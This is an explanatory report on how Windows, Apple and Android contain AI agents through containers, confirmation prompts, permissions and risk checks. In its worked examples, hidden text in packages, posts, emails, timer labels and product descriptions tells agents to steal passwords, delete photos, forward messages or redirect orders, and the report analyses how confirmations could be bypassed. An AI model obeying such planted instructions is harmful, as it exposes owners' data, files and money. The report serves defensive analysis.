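MXC's containment depends on developers adopting it, and they have done so fairly quickly. In June, Microsoft named two users of MXC: OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, and Nvidia's OpenShell, which packages long-running agents with limits around them. Hermes Agent planned to add both MXC and OpenShell to its Windows app. By October, according to JC's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida* (2026), MXC also supported Replit, LM Studio and OpenAI's Codex, and would later support Meta's personal agent Muse and products from Anthropic and Perplexity.

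Most of these are tools for programmers. They generate and run a lot of code, the work process containers suit best, and their users can cope with a policy that occasionally blocks something. An agent that sorts a family's photos or answers the family's email would test the containers differently, because it needs access to personal files and accounts.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on stage with Microsoft's chief executive in October that MXC would "revolutionize how agents are built and deployed" and that without it agents were a "nonstarter", Millward reports. Nvidia has built its own product on MXC, so his praise is not independent evidence that the containers work.

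### Rules from company administrators

When Microsoft released MXC in October, it left each agent's policy mainly to the agent's developer. Microsoft also wants companies to set their own limits through Intune, its service for managing work computers, and to distinguish agents from employees through Entra, its sign-in service. Agent 365, a console for overseeing agents, would connect the two.

These controls arrived later than the containers. In June, Windows Mode's *Build 2026* reported that the Agent 365 connection would arrive in July. When MXC became generally available in October, Microsoft still described the Entra and Agent 365 features as coming soon, and Exame listed the Intune policies among the features left for later.

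At the Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft (2026) wrote that Intune was "rolling out" policies for the files and networks that MXC containers can use. Microsoft added that it was still expanding coverage and enforcement. *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026), published three days later, describes the policies as a private preview, open only to selected customers and limited to process isolation. The status of Entra identity support is less clear. NexPanama's *Microsoft celebra Ignite 2026 e impulsa el «ecosistema frontera»* includes the feature in its summary of the conference but gives no release status.

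An administrator creates the policy on an Intune page called "Agent containment (Preview)". The policy can apply to every known agent that uses MXC or only to chosen ones, and it sets each folder to "Deny", "Read-only" or "Read-write". Clubic reports that the Intune restrictions apply independently of the permissions that developers set. A company could therefore block agents from its payroll folder even if an agent's developer had asked for access to the whole drive. Home users don't get the Intune restrictions, so they depend on the developer's judgement.

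The Entra feature addresses a gap that process containers leave. Code in a process container still runs under the owner's account, so an online service may mistake an agent's request for the owner's. Nair gives the example of a company that blocks an employee from its data because the employee's computer doesn't meet its security rules. If the employee then asks an AI agent to fetch something from the inbox, the agent may get around the block. Giving the agent its own identity would let the company write a separate rule for it.

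For agents that don't use MXC, Intune can now, in a public preview, mark a PC as noncompliant if it has an unapproved agent installed, and the company can then block that PC from its online resources. This doesn't contain the agent, which can still read whatever is on the PC. Administrators specify the unwanted programs by the product codes in their Windows installers, so an agent run without such an installer may go unnoticed. Burgerhout notes that Microsoft's conference materials don't explain how Intune discovers agents or what counts as one, and says he would test that first.

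### Why a broad policy protects little

Windows enforces the policy it is given, even a careless one. Suppose the developer of the website agent gets tired of refused requests, gives the agent read and write access to the owner's whole user folder and turns on outbound connections. The agent then downloads a software package whose instructions contain hidden text telling it to collect saved passwords and send them to a stranger. It searches the user folder, opens the files where programs keep passwords and uploads them. Windows allows every step because the policy does. Learning mode would not help, since it records refusals and there would be none.

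Under the narrow policy, the same attack would fail when the agent tried to open the first password file, provided it did so from inside the container. The agent also couldn't send out anything worth stealing that it found in the website folder. It could still do damage there, for example by deleting source files, which are easy to restore from a backup, or by adding a malicious script that goes live when the developer next publishes the site and does harm until somebody notices it.

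Network rules are also hard to keep narrow. An agent may need to download a library from a code-sharing site, so the developer allows that site's address. But anyone can open an account there, so a rule that checks only the address would also let the agent upload data to an attacker's account. It would be safer to download the library before the agent starts and then leave the network off.

Exame also points out that the system enforces the rules, but companies must choose them. They have to decide which folders a customer-service agent may open and whether a finance agent may combine spreadsheets about different customers. They can't settle either question by copying a sample policy.

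Because MXC policies can apply to single commands, developers can divide a task so that no step has more access than it needs. For example, an agent that removes duplicate photos could first run with read-only access to the photo library and write a list of suspected duplicates to a separate folder. After the owner reviews the list, a short program with write access but no network connection could delete the chosen photos. The agent might still mistake two different portraits for duplicates, but it could not delete either before the owner had seen the list.

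## Apple: App Intents, Siri AI and the confirmation of risky actions

Apple's developer documentation seems to let each iPhone app's developer decide when the app asks its user before doing something drastic. The reference page *requestConfirmation()* describes a function, available since iOS 16, that shows the user a confirmation prompt. Apple advises developers to call it before any work that "might be destructive or unsafe", but an app that doesn't call it won't show the prompt. If the user confirms, the app continues, and if the user cancels, the function raises an error and the app can stop.

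That description is correct but no longer complete. In iOS 27, released in September 2026, the system can also ask the owner to confirm an action before the app's code starts, even if the developer never wrote a prompt. This check applies when Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt assistant, uses an action that follows one of Apple's standard descriptions.

### How an app's action becomes one of Siri's tools

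An App Intent is an action that an app declares so that Siri and other system features can run it, such as sending a message or placing an order. People can also run these actions from the Shortcuts app or the iPhone's Action button. In iOS 27, Siri's model can choose among the actions itself and chain several from different apps. NowSecure, which tests the security of mobile apps, gives the example of a business trip. In response to one request, Siri could draw up the plan, summarize an email, book a table and share the itinerary with colleagues. Developers still choose which actions to offer but no longer control when Siri selects them.

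An app schema is Apple's standard description of a common kind of action, such as deleting photos or creating a timer. Developers match their own intents to a schema so that Siri can interpret those intents. In its 2026 security talk, Apple used the example of Loose Leaf, an invented social network whose photo-deletion intent adopts the deleteAssets schema. The intent then becomes one of the tools that Siri's model can choose from, so hidden text in something Siri has read could lead the model to choose deletion.

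### The check before an action runs

The system's check works as follows.

1. The developer writes an intent and adopts a schema. The intent automatically takes on the schema's risk data, which Apple assigns according to the action's side effects. Apple treats deleting things, sending data out and changing shared content as riskier than other effects.
2. The owner asks Siri for something. The model picks an intent and fills in the details, such as which photos to delete.
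3. Before the intent runs, the system passes its risk data to a risk evaluation component. This component also receives information about the current state of the device, and uses both to rate the action.
4. If the rating is high, the system asks the owner to confirm. Otherwise the intent runs straight away.
5. If the owner confirms, the intent runs. If the owner declines, the system never starts it.

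With requestConfirmation, the app's code is already running when the prompt appears, so if a developer places the call after a deletion, the prompt comes too late to prevent it. The system's own prompt appears before any of the intent's code runs and requires no extra work from the developer.

Suppose the owner of Loose Leaf asks Siri to summarize friends' posts, and one post contains hidden text telling the assistant to delete the owner's tea-party photos. The model follows the text and selects the photo-deletion intent. Because the schema marks that action as destructive, it is rated high-risk and a prompt asks the owner to confirm the deletion. The owner only wanted a summary, so they decline, and the photos are kept even though the model followed the attacker's instruction.

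The confirmation prompt is less useful when the attack resembles the owner's request. If the owner asked Siri to delete two blurred photos and the hidden text added forty good ones, the owner would expect a deletion prompt. They would notice the problem only if the prompt showed which photos, or at least how many, would be deleted. Apple doesn't specify in its talk how much detail the prompt contains.

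An app can supply that detail itself. In *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer wanted Siri to warn that a command would delete 42 database entries and ask whether to proceed. An Apple engineer pointed to requestConfirmation for developers who want their own prompt. The app can determine how many entries it is about to delete, while the system has more information about what Siri has been doing, so a developer of a risky action has good reason to use both the app's prompt and the system's. It is unclear whether the owner would then have to answer two prompts in a row.

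The same engineer wrote that Siri "may automatically confirm" intents with side effects such as deletions, meaning that Siri may ask the owner to confirm them. In the talk, Apple said that high-risk actions are "more likely" to trigger a prompt. Neither statement guarantees a prompt for every deletion, so a developer who wants one every time has to code it.

### A timer with a hostile label

Setting a timer may be less harmless than it seems, because Apple's createTimer schema has an optional text label that the model fills in. But an owner who had to confirm every timer would soon be annoyed.

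An attacker could use a timer's label to store instructions for later. For example, the owner asks Siri to summarize an email that contains hidden instructions to set a two-hour timer, with a label instructing any assistant that reads it to send the owner's latest messages to a certain address. Nothing visibly bad happens. An hour later, the owner asks Siri how long the timers have left. Siri retrieves the list, and the attacker's instruction enters a conversation unrelated to the email.

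Apple concludes that it isn't safe to always skip confirmation for timers. Their risk depends on the situation, so the evaluation considers the device's state as well as the schema. Apple's example suggests that a timer the owner requests with no earlier context could run without confirmation, while one that Siri tries to set while processing a stranger's email could require it. However, Apple doesn't list what the device's state includes, or confirm that it covers where the text in a conversation came from.

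A prompt would stop this attack only if the owner recognized it as odd. A prompt about "a two-hour timer" would look like a mistake by Siri, and the owner might accept it just to continue. A prompt with the full label would look alarming. If the owner accepted the prompt, the system could still stop the attack when Siri tried to send the messages as the label instructed, because Apple treats sending data out as risky.

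### What the schema leaves out

The risk data describes a kind of action, which may not match what the developer's code does. On Apple's *App Intents & Siri Q&A* forum in June 2026, a developer whose app has tasks linked to people asked whether it was acceptable to "shoehorn" those tasks into Apple's schema for reminders. Another, who wanted Siri to copy an image from the screen into an app, tried the schema for adding pictures to an album.

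Borrowing a schema is understandable when none fits, but the intent would presumably take on that schema's risk data too. If an app's "create reminder" action also emailed the person concerned, the system would start from the risk of a reminder, so the developer would have to add a confirmation for the email. NowSecure advises security teams to check whether their apps use schemas properly and which actions need confirmation.

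The system may also need help to recognize shared content. Deleting a photo from a family album, for example, affects everyone who uses the album. Apple's *App Intents updates* lists a June 2026 addition that developers can adopt so that people get a prompt before destructive or sensitive actions on shared or publicly accessible items. An app that keeps its own shared albums would have to adopt this addition to get the extra protection.

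### Locked phones

Siri works on a locked iPhone, which helps someone whose hands are full. But a thief, or a colleague who picks the phone up from a desk, can also ask Siri to do things. Apple's main defence is to make people unlock the phone before a risky action runs.

Each schema has a default authentication policy, which Apple sets according to how sensitive the action and its data are. In its talk, Apple gave the hypothetical example of a schema for deleting photos that requires authentication by default. A developer who adopts that schema without specifying a policy gets the default. Developers can choose a stricter policy, but choosing a weaker one causes a build error, and the error message includes the minimum policy allowed.

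Apple doesn't explain the one-way rule at length, but a fixed minimum means that owners don't have to rely on every developer to be careful. If developers could weaken the policy, one photo app might delete pictures from a locked phone while another refused, and an owner might discover the difference only after losing something. Developers may still know of risks that Apple can't anticipate. A timer label is trivial in a cooking app, but in an app for nurses it might contain a patient's name, so that developer could reasonably require an unlocked phone.

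This rule is easier to verify than the risk-based prompt. A developer can test it by locking a phone and asking Siri to delete a photo, whereas the result of the risk evaluation can change with circumstances that Apple hasn't described. In a reply on another forum thread, *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, Apple describes both confirmations and device unlocking as checks that the system triggers through "dynamic risk evaluation", so the system may also require an unlock in situations that the fixed policy doesn't cover.

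Requiring the phone to be unlocked doesn't protect against hidden text in an email that the owner opens, because the phone is already unlocked. It also doesn't confirm that the owner is the one speaking, since the owner may have unlocked the phone and handed it to a child.

### Intents without a schema

Developers can also write custom intents that don't follow any schema. They set the authentication policy for these themselves, and Apple's engineer told them to use requestConfirmation if they want a prompt. NowSecure warns that authentication policies don't apply automatically to every intent, so a configuration mistake could expose a sensitive function.

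In the talk, Apple did not make clear whether a custom intent has some general risk rating or none. It first said that the system assigns risk data to all intents, then that the data technically belongs to the schemas.

During the summer of 2026, developers weren't sure whether Siri AI could use custom intents. One, whose app tracked contacts and visits, asked on Apple's forum whether its actions, which matched none of Apple's categories, would work with the new Siri without extra effort. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a developer with the same question described the documentation as "ambiguous and at times contradictory". If Siri AI couldn't use custom intents, their weaker safeguards would matter less, because a person would have to start each intent through a shortcut or a button.

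### Agents that run inside an app

Developers can also use Apple's Foundation Models framework to build their own agent into an app. The agent's tools are functions in the app, and Apple doesn't say that the system's risk evaluation covers them. Developers can instead use onToolCall, a function that runs before every tool call.

Loose Leaf's agent, for instance, has a tool that orders tea. The attached code checks the name of each tool the model calls. If it is the ordering tool, the code prompts the user to confirm. If the user refuses, the code returns control to the agent without placing the order. One check covers every tool, so the developer doesn't have to remember to add a prompt to each one.

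However, the developer decides which tools need a confirmation prompt and has to write it. Apple's sample code lets every tool except the ordering tool run without asking, even though the agent can also post to a public feed, which Apple's own analysis of the app identifies as a way for private data to leak. The sample is only a demonstration, but a developer who copied it would leave that route open. Requiring confirmation for every tool and then exempting the ones known to be harmless would be safer, because any tool added later would require confirmation by default.

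A second attachment point, historyTransform, changes what the model reads and runs before each pass of the model over the conversation. Developers can use it to mark text from a public feed as untrusted, or to replace personal details with a placeholder. Replacing the details is the stronger measure because the model can't leak an address it never received. Apple warns that an attacker may be able to write text that cancels the effect of the untrusted markers. Apple used some of the techniques in the talk when it designed Siri AI, but didn't specify which.

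The three kinds of action compare as follows.

| Action | Who decides whether to ask the owner | If the developer adds no check | On a locked phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent that adopts a schema | The system, and also the developer if they add a prompt | The system still rates the action and may ask | The schema's policy applies, and the developer can only tighten it |
| Intent without a schema | Mainly the developer | Apple promises no prompt | The developer sets the policy |
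| Tool of an agent inside an app | The developer | The tool runs without a prompt | The developer has to restrict risky tools |

NowSecure notes that Google is pursuing a similar approach to Apple's intents with AppFunctions on Android.

### What Apple hasn't published

Apple has described how the check is arranged but has given few details that would let outsiders judge how well it works. It hasn't said what level of risk triggers a prompt, what information about the device is used to rate the risk, or whether fixed rules or another AI model produce the rating. It has given no figures for how often people see prompts or how often the check lets a harmful action through.

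Some of this may be worth keeping secret, because an attacker who knew exactly what raised the rating could design an attack to stay below the threshold. But publishing how often prompts appear would help outsiders judge whether owners are likely to read them or tap through them, and it would be of little use to an attacker.

Developers have asked for more control and more information. In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, one developer asked Apple whether:

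- an intent can declare its own level of risk;
- an app can demand a further identity check before a sensitive operation;
- Apple supports an audit trail, so that an app can show users what Siri did on their behalf and when;
- the system has a way of handling a task of several steps that fails partway through.

An Apple engineer replied that the session was about the Foundation Models framework and suggested asking in the main forums. The security talk covers part of the first question but none of the others. According to the talk, an intent takes its risk data from its schema, and a developer can add a prompt to any intent.

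A request from August 2026, titled *Enhancement*, went further. Its writer wanted a checkpoint to run before every intent and receive the action, its details and the calling agent's identity. The checkpoint would then allow the action, warn the person, require confirmation or refuse, and save a receipt on the device. Financial transfers would always need confirmation. The writer makes ThumbGate, a similar tool for coding agents, and so has a commercial interest in the idea, but the gap is real. A bank, for example, can't register a rule that Siri must never combine the bank's payment action with text from an email. Apple doesn't appear to have replied.

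iPhones do keep some records. SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* describes the Apple Intelligence Report, with which owners can export a list of the requests that their phone sent to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI tasks too demanding for the device. But Siri does as much as it can on the phone, so many requests would never appear in this report. The new Siri app also saves conversations and syncs them between the owner's devices. Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts* treats this as a privacy problem and explains how to delete the history automatically.

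The saved conversation might be the best evidence available to someone investigating a suspicious deletion. It should show what the owner asked for and how Siri replied, but it isn't designed to record which intent ran, with what details, or whether the owner confirmed it. An app could log the intents it runs, but that log would cover only that app.

### The first release and Excluded Apps

Apple released Siri AI cautiously. According to International Business Times' *Apple Releases iOS 27 With Long-Awaited Siri AI Overhaul*, it began as an English-language beta that people had to turn on in Settings, and some had to join a waitlist. It needs an iPhone 15 Pro or newer. Apple added five more languages in October.

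Siri AI draws on messages, emails, calendars and other personal data, so owners soon wanted to keep it out of certain apps. In the first version of iOS 27, they could turn off "Show Content in Search" in an app's search settings. Engadget's *Siri can index more of your personal data* reports that Siri would then say it couldn't find that app's messages, even if the owner asked for them directly. The owner had to change the setting separately for each app, and could still have Siri interpret a screenshot of the messages.

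At the end of October, iOS 27.2 gave Siri access to more data, including voicemails and photos sent in Messages, according to Engadget's *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*. The same update introduced Excluded Apps, a single list of apps that Siri, search and suggestions may not use. To block apps, the owner taps Excluded Apps in the Siri section of Settings, then Add Apps, and selects them, according to BGR's *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access*.

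According to Engadget's *The underrated iOS setting that lets you exclude apps from Siri*, Siri can't take actions in an excluded app, search its content or read it on the screen. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks all operating systems should consider similar controls.

Apple presents the list as a privacy feature, but it also offers some protection against prompt injection. Excluding Mail stops Siri from reading strangers' emails, which are one of the easiest ways for an attacker to reach it. Excluding a banking app stops Siri from using that app's actions, whatever instructions it has picked up elsewhere. Unlike the risk rating, the list doesn't require the system to judge whether a request is suspicious.

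The setting is crude because it covers everything in an app, so excluding Mail means giving up Siri's help with email altogether. An owner can't let Siri read messages but not send them, or let it search the inbox for a booking but ignore unknown senders. Siri can presumably still access a screenshot of an excluded chat unless the owner also excludes Photos. iOS excludes no apps by default, so people who never open the setting don't benefit from it.

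Users who don't want the new assistant can go back to the older version with the Siri Classic option in the Screen Time settings.

### Skills and the opening to all apps

In Siri AI's first months, its most advanced abilities worked mainly with Apple's own apps. On 3 November 2026, Apple released a developer preview with the test versions of iOS 27.3 and its other systems. According to ETV Bharat's *Apple Expands Siri AI App-Integration To All Developers* (2026), any app will be able to offer its content and actions to Siri AI through App Intents, for tasks such as booking a table or placing an order.

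Apple also introduced skills, which let developers teach Siri to combine several actions in response to one request. In June, a participant at one of Apple's developer sessions had asked why the company preferred hard-coded schemas to the written skill descriptions that other companies' assistants use. Schemas are more restrictive, but Apple can attach risk data and a minimum authentication policy to them. Infobae's *Apple permitirá usar Siri AI con la voz de otras aplicaciones* (2026) reports that Siri will now also be able to show content that doesn't fit a predefined format. If Apple also allows actions that don't fit a predefined schema, it will need another way to assess their risk.

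A skill can also fail partway through a task. Suppose a travel app offers a skill that cancels a hotel, books another and emails the new address to a companion. If the cancellation succeeds and the booking fails, the owner has no room. If the system asks about each action separately, the owner gets several prompts for one request. If it asks once at the start, the owner approves the later steps before Siri has read the new hotel's web page, which might contain hidden instructions. Apple hasn't publicly explained how it will handle these problems.

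Another change lets people leave out the app's name. Infobae, citing The Verge's account of Apple's documentation, reports that this will work when the app is in the foreground, when the conversation is already about it, or when it has a Live Activity, an updating notice on the lock screen. In Apple's example, a person who has ordered a ride watches its progress on the lock screen and tells Siri to change the pickup point. If the authentication policy for that action doesn't require unlocking the phone first, anyone standing near it could send the car somewhere else.

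Apple has postponed some of the rules for apps that use these features. Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026) reports that Apple promised to publish more about its terms and policies and will accept these apps in the App Store from the spring of 2027. In late November, iOS 27.3 was still in testing, and The News International's *Apple iOS 27.3 update* gave the first half of December as its expected release date. Siri AI was still unavailable on iPhones in the European Union.

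### Other companies' agents on the Mac

On a Mac, people can also install agents from other companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and these agents don't need App Intents to work with other apps. Many request Full Disk Access, a permission that lets a program view, change or delete files throughout the system. An agent with that permission can delete a photo file without going through Siri's risk evaluation.

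In November 2026, Apple tightened Mac app permissions. International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* reports that in macOS 27.2, a single setting called Device Control and Data Access let an app send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other apps. The second test version of macOS 27.3 splits this setting in two. Accessibility is for assistive technology, such as tools for people who can't use a mouse, and System & App Protection Override is for programs that automate tasks by controlling other apps.

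Under the override setting, the owner can choose which apps an agent may control, for example Mail but not Messages. This gives finer control than the Windows preview, where a single choice covers six folders. The owner can also require an agent to ask each time it needs access. Full Disk Access still exists, but its approval screen now explains what the permission exposes and encourages owners to share particular folders instead.

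A new indicator in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that several early testers complained they couldn't dismiss it. One found it especially annoying for window managers, which control other apps all the time. If a harmless tool keeps the indicator lit almost constantly, the user is unlikely to notice when an agent starts controlling Mail.

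The new choices apply only to new requests for permission. An agent that already has Full Disk Access keeps it until its owner reduces that access in Settings. An agent with permission to control Mail can still read strangers' messages and send mail, so hidden text in one email could make it forward other emails.

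## Android: AppFunctions, screen automation and Gemini

Siri AI acts in other apps mainly through actions that their developers have declared. Google's assistant, Gemini, can do the same on Android through a system called AppFunctions. It can also operate apps whose developers have declared no actions, by reading the screen and tapping buttons. Google calls this screen automation in its help pages and Computer Control in its developer documentation.

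AppFunctions and Computer Control differ mainly in who decides what Gemini can do. According to Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system*, developers are "fully in control" of AppFunctions, whereas with Computer Control "the OEM-preloaded assistant is in control", meaning the assistant that the manufacturer installs on the phone.

### Actions that an app declares

An AppFunction is a piece of an app's code that the developer offers to assistants. It has a name, a plain-language description and a list of inputs, each with a fixed type such as text or a date. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* gives the example of a to-do app with a createTask function, whose inputs are a title, a due time and a location. Android keeps an index of the functions on the phone. If the owner asks for a reminder to pick up a package at work at 5 PM, the assistant searches the index, picks createTask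 and fills in the inputs. The to-do app then creates the task on the phone without opening on the screen.

Typed inputs restrict Gemini to the actions the developer chose to offer and prevent it from entering a sentence where the function expects a date. They don't restrict the content of text fields, so an attacker's instruction could end up in a task's title, much like the hostile timer label in Apple's example.

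*The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) presented Samsung's photo app as an early example of AppFunctions. On a Galaxy S26, an owner can ask Gemini for pictures of their cat, view them in Gemini and send them to friends. By then, Gemini could also use AppFunctions in calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several manufacturers.

Google's overview mentions no equivalent of the risk data in Apple's schemas. Developers can describe constraints on the use of their functions, but these descriptions only guide the assistant, and the model may not follow them. A developer who wants a confirmation prompt before every deletion would presumably have to build it into the app.

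In one of Google's examples, a user asks Gemini to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. Gemini calls the email app's search function, reads the result and calls a function in the shopping app. If the email contains a hidden instruction, the model reads it before choosing the second call, so it could influence that choice. Android can check whether Gemini may use the shopping app, but not whether the items came from the recipe.

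### Who may call a function, and how an app refuses

An app can always call its own functions, but it needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission to call another app's. Android grants this permission "only to authorized system assistants", so a developer can't simply release a new assistant in the app store and start controlling people's calendars. The caller must also be on an allowlist on the device, according to a comment in a copy of Android's source code published by the e Foundation, which makes its own version of Android.

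A developer who writes as utzcoz (2026) read the source code and described what happens when Gemini calls a function. Android verifies the caller's identity, applies any employer policy, and checks that the caller has access to the app and that the function is switched on. If any check fails, the function doesn't run.

Android also logs the call and keeps the record for seven days. The record includes the assistant, the app, the time and whether the call came from a request or a schedule. It can also link back to the conversation. The fields that utzcoz lists don't include the function's name or its inputs. An owner investigating a missing note could see that Gemini had used the notes app, but would need the conversation or the app's own records to learn what it did there.

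Developers have several ways to refuse:

- They can declare no functions, in which case assistants have nothing to call.
- They can switch off a function while the app is running, and Android will reject calls to it.
- Since Android 17, they can tie a function to a particular screen in the app, so that it disappears when the screen closes.
- They can reject a particular assistant in the app's own code, because Android passes the caller's name and signing certificate along with the request. (A signing certificate identifies who made an app.)

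Developers are less likely to expose an app's functions to Gemini by accident than these options suggest, because they must first register the app with Google's Connected Apps programme, which was still in preview in late November 2026. Until Google publishes the connection, only testers the developer has chosen can use it.

The e Foundation's copy of the code also contains a "trusted" version of the permission, reserved for system components that meet Google's privacy requirements. According to a code comment, apps "are not able to opt-out" of callers that have it. Google's current reference page names a different system-level permission, so the trusted version may no longer be in use.

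Owners have less control at first. Google's *AppFunctionManager* describes a setting, added in an update after Android 17, that developers use to declare that their app supports permission decisions while it is running. If a developer hasn't done so, Android gives the caller "always allow" access by default, and an owner who objects has to find the permission in the system settings. Google plans to ignore this setting in a future release, presumably so that every app has to support permission decisions while running.

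### Where an automated app runs

For screen automation, the assistant must also hold the ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL permission. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, the assistant asks Android for a session and names up to six apps to use. Android allows one session at a time. The code that utzcoz read in March allowed five at once, so Google may have tightened the limit.

Android then opens the apps on a virtual display, which exists in the phone's memory but isn't shown on the physical screen, so the owner can keep reading or texting. Android Authority notes that the same technology lets a Chromebook show an app running on a phone.

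Gemini views the app through screenshots of a virtual display, which is separate from the owner's screen. After each screenshot, it chooses an action, sends a tap, swipe or text to the virtual display, and takes another screenshot.

This separation is narrower than the one in the Windows agent workspace, where an agent has its own account and can't open most of the owner's profile. On Android, the agent works in the owner's copy of the app, with the owner's login, address book and order history. This access makes requests such as "reorder the groceries I bought last week" possible, but Gemini could probably also do anything else in the app that the owner could do without entering another password.

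### A grocery order from request to payment

Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes most of what happens when a device owner asks Gemini to order milk and eggs for delivery to their mother's house.

Gemini first checks whether the shop is available as a Connected App. If it is, Gemini uses that connection; otherwise it uses screen automation. It may ask how many eggs the owner wants, and may show a plan for the owner to confirm or change.

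Android then shows its own permission dialog, where the owner can allow the session, refuse it or always allow it. In a test version of Android 16, 9to5Google found that "Ask every time" was the default. An owner who picks "Always allow" won't see the dialog for later tasks. Android also won't start a session while the phone is locked.

The grocery app opens on the virtual display and Gemini starts filling the basket. A notification shows its progress. The owner can tap "View progress" to open a live view of the app's screen, and can tap "Stop task" or "Take control" at any time. Gemini keeps working if the owner closes the chat.

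Google writes that Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation before changing delivery details to send an order to an address that isn't the owner's. If the app requires the owner to sign in, Gemini may pause and ask them to take control. Google tells people to type passwords and card details directly into the app and never into the chat.

According to utzcoz, the owner can take control in two ways. Android can move the app from the virtual display to the phone's ordinary screen, or the owner can touch the live view, and the assistant's own software relays the touches to the app. With the live view, keeping a password from Gemini would depend on how Google wrote the assistant as well as on Android.

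Gemini should stop at the checkout and leave the owner to review the basket and pay. If the owner never completes the order, the groceries may stay in the basket.

Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, describes a real Gemini order for restaurant food through the Indian app Zomato. Gemini got out of a screen about dark mode, found the restaurant and the dish, chose a portion size and added the meal to the basket along with a free dessert. Then it stopped and asked Siddiqui to pay. The pause worked, but a single order without an attacker can't show how often it fails. The dessert was welcome, but its addition shows why it is useful to check the basket before paying.

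### How firmly Google promises a confirmation

Press coverage tends to treat the final confirmation as a fixed rule. Siddiqui writes that Gemini "stops just before checkout so you can confirm". TecnoAndroid's *Gemini Task Automation arriva a 134 app, da Uber a Excel* says that payment and any final steps needing confirmation are left to the user.

Google's wording is more cautious:

| Step | Google's wording |
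|---|---|
| Sensitive tasks such as purchases | Gemini is "designed to alert users" beforehand |
| "Certain tasks" | Gemini "will pause" and ask the owner to take control |
| Entering passwords or payment details, finalizing a transaction, signing in, creating an account | Gemini "may pause" and ask the owner to take control |
| Sending a message, changing a delivery address | Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation |

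Google uses the firm wording "will pause" only for tasks that it doesn't name in that sentence, and switches to "may" when it names them. It also warns that Gemini could complete a purchase without permission, and tells owners that they are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases. The warning suggests that Android doesn't block every purchase the owner hasn't confirmed.

The press accounts are probably right about what usually happens, but users who think the pause is guaranteed have little reason to watch. Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk", which fits poorly with a feature that its *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) promotes as working in the background. Microsoft's similar advice about Copilot Actions has the same problem.

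### Which checks Android enforces

According to the developer documentation, the assistant "can hand over control to the user", for example to confirm a transaction. Android provides the handover mechanism, and the assistant decides when to use it.

During screen automation, Android would have difficulty judging how risky an action is, because it receives only a tap at a certain point on the display. A tap on "Add eggs" and a tap on "Place order" are the same kind of event, and only a program that interprets the screen image can distinguish them. With AppFunctions, Android receives the name of the function, so Google could assign it a level of risk, as Apple does.

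The controls in the grocery order therefore give very different levels of assurance.

| Control | Who carries it out | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to start a session | Android | The owner chose "Always allow" earlier |
| Unlocked phone at the start | Android | A flaw in Android |
| Block on Android's own permission screens | Android | A flaw in Android |
| Limit to the apps named for the session | Android, in its strict mode | The older, looser mode is in use |
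| Progress notification and live view | Gemini, using Android's display tools | The owner doesn't look |
| Stopping or taking over | The owner | The owner acts too late |
| "Take control" for passwords and payment | Gemini | Gemini doesn't recognize the step |
| Confirmation of messages and address changes | Gemini | Gemini doesn't recognize the step |

The block on permission screens stops Gemini from granting the grocery app access to the owner's location, for example. The limit on apps is less certain, because the code that utzcoz read contained both a strict mode, in which a session can open only the apps named at the start, and an older mode, in which it can open nearly anything except the permission screens. Google writes that Gemini is "designed to restrict its activity" to relevant apps and actions. Android can enforce the limit on apps, but the limit on actions depends on Gemini.

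The shop can add a stronger check itself by requiring a password or a code from the bank for each payment in its app. Gemini will then probably be unable to continue until the device's owner steps in. An app with a saved card and a single order button offers no such protection.

### Hidden text in the grocery app

Google warns that injected text might make Gemini place an order without the owner's confirmation, change the delivery address or other information, or send messages through an app's chat during a task. Researchers have already hijacked Gemini through calendar invitations.

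In the grocery order, an outside seller could put the text in a product description, with instructions for any AI reading the page to replace the delivery address with the seller's, add an expensive item and place the order. Gemini reads the description in a screenshot while looking for eggs. If the model follows the instructions, Android receives a series of taps in an app that the owner allowed Gemini to use, and carries them out.

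The remaining safeguard is Gemini's own confirmation. Google's help page doesn't specify whether the model that operates the app also decides when to ask, or whether a separate program does. If the same model does both, text that gets it to place the order could also get it to skip the confirmation. A separate program would make the attack harder, because the attacker would have to get past both it and the model. The owner might also notice the order in the live view, if they were watching during the few seconds when it was placed.

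In Android's strict mode, the hijacked session can't open the owner's banking app unless Gemini named that app at the start. The attacker can still misuse whatever the grocery app offers, including the saved card and the chat with the driver.

"Always allow" weakens the limit because Gemini could then start a new session in a different app without a dialog. None of the session checks that utzcoz describes tests whether the owner asked for the session. Google promises that automations begin with the owner's command, but the promise seems to be about how Gemini behaves.

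### From six apps to 114

Google announced screen automation in February 2026 as a beta for the Galaxy S26 series and some Pixel 10 phones in the United States and South Korea. McCullough described support for a small selection of food delivery, grocery and ride apps. Siddiqui reports that the rollout began in March with six apps: Lyft, Uber, Grubhub, DoorDash, Uber Eats and Starbucks. During the beta, the feature worked only in English and only for adults with personal Google accounts. Google excluded accounts managed by employers, schools or parents.

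In May, Google made task automation the centrepiece of Gemini Intelligence, a set of AI features for newer phones (Kantra, 2026, *Android's new Gemini AI acts on your behalf. Here's the catch*). By July, Google claimed support for more than 40 apps. In November, it expanded task automation to Britain, India and Japan, according to *Gemini Intelligence expands to India with support for devices beyond Pixels* (Kumari). Supported phones now include Samsung's latest folding models and the Motorola Signature 27. TecnoAndroid reports that the feature still hasn't reached the European Union.

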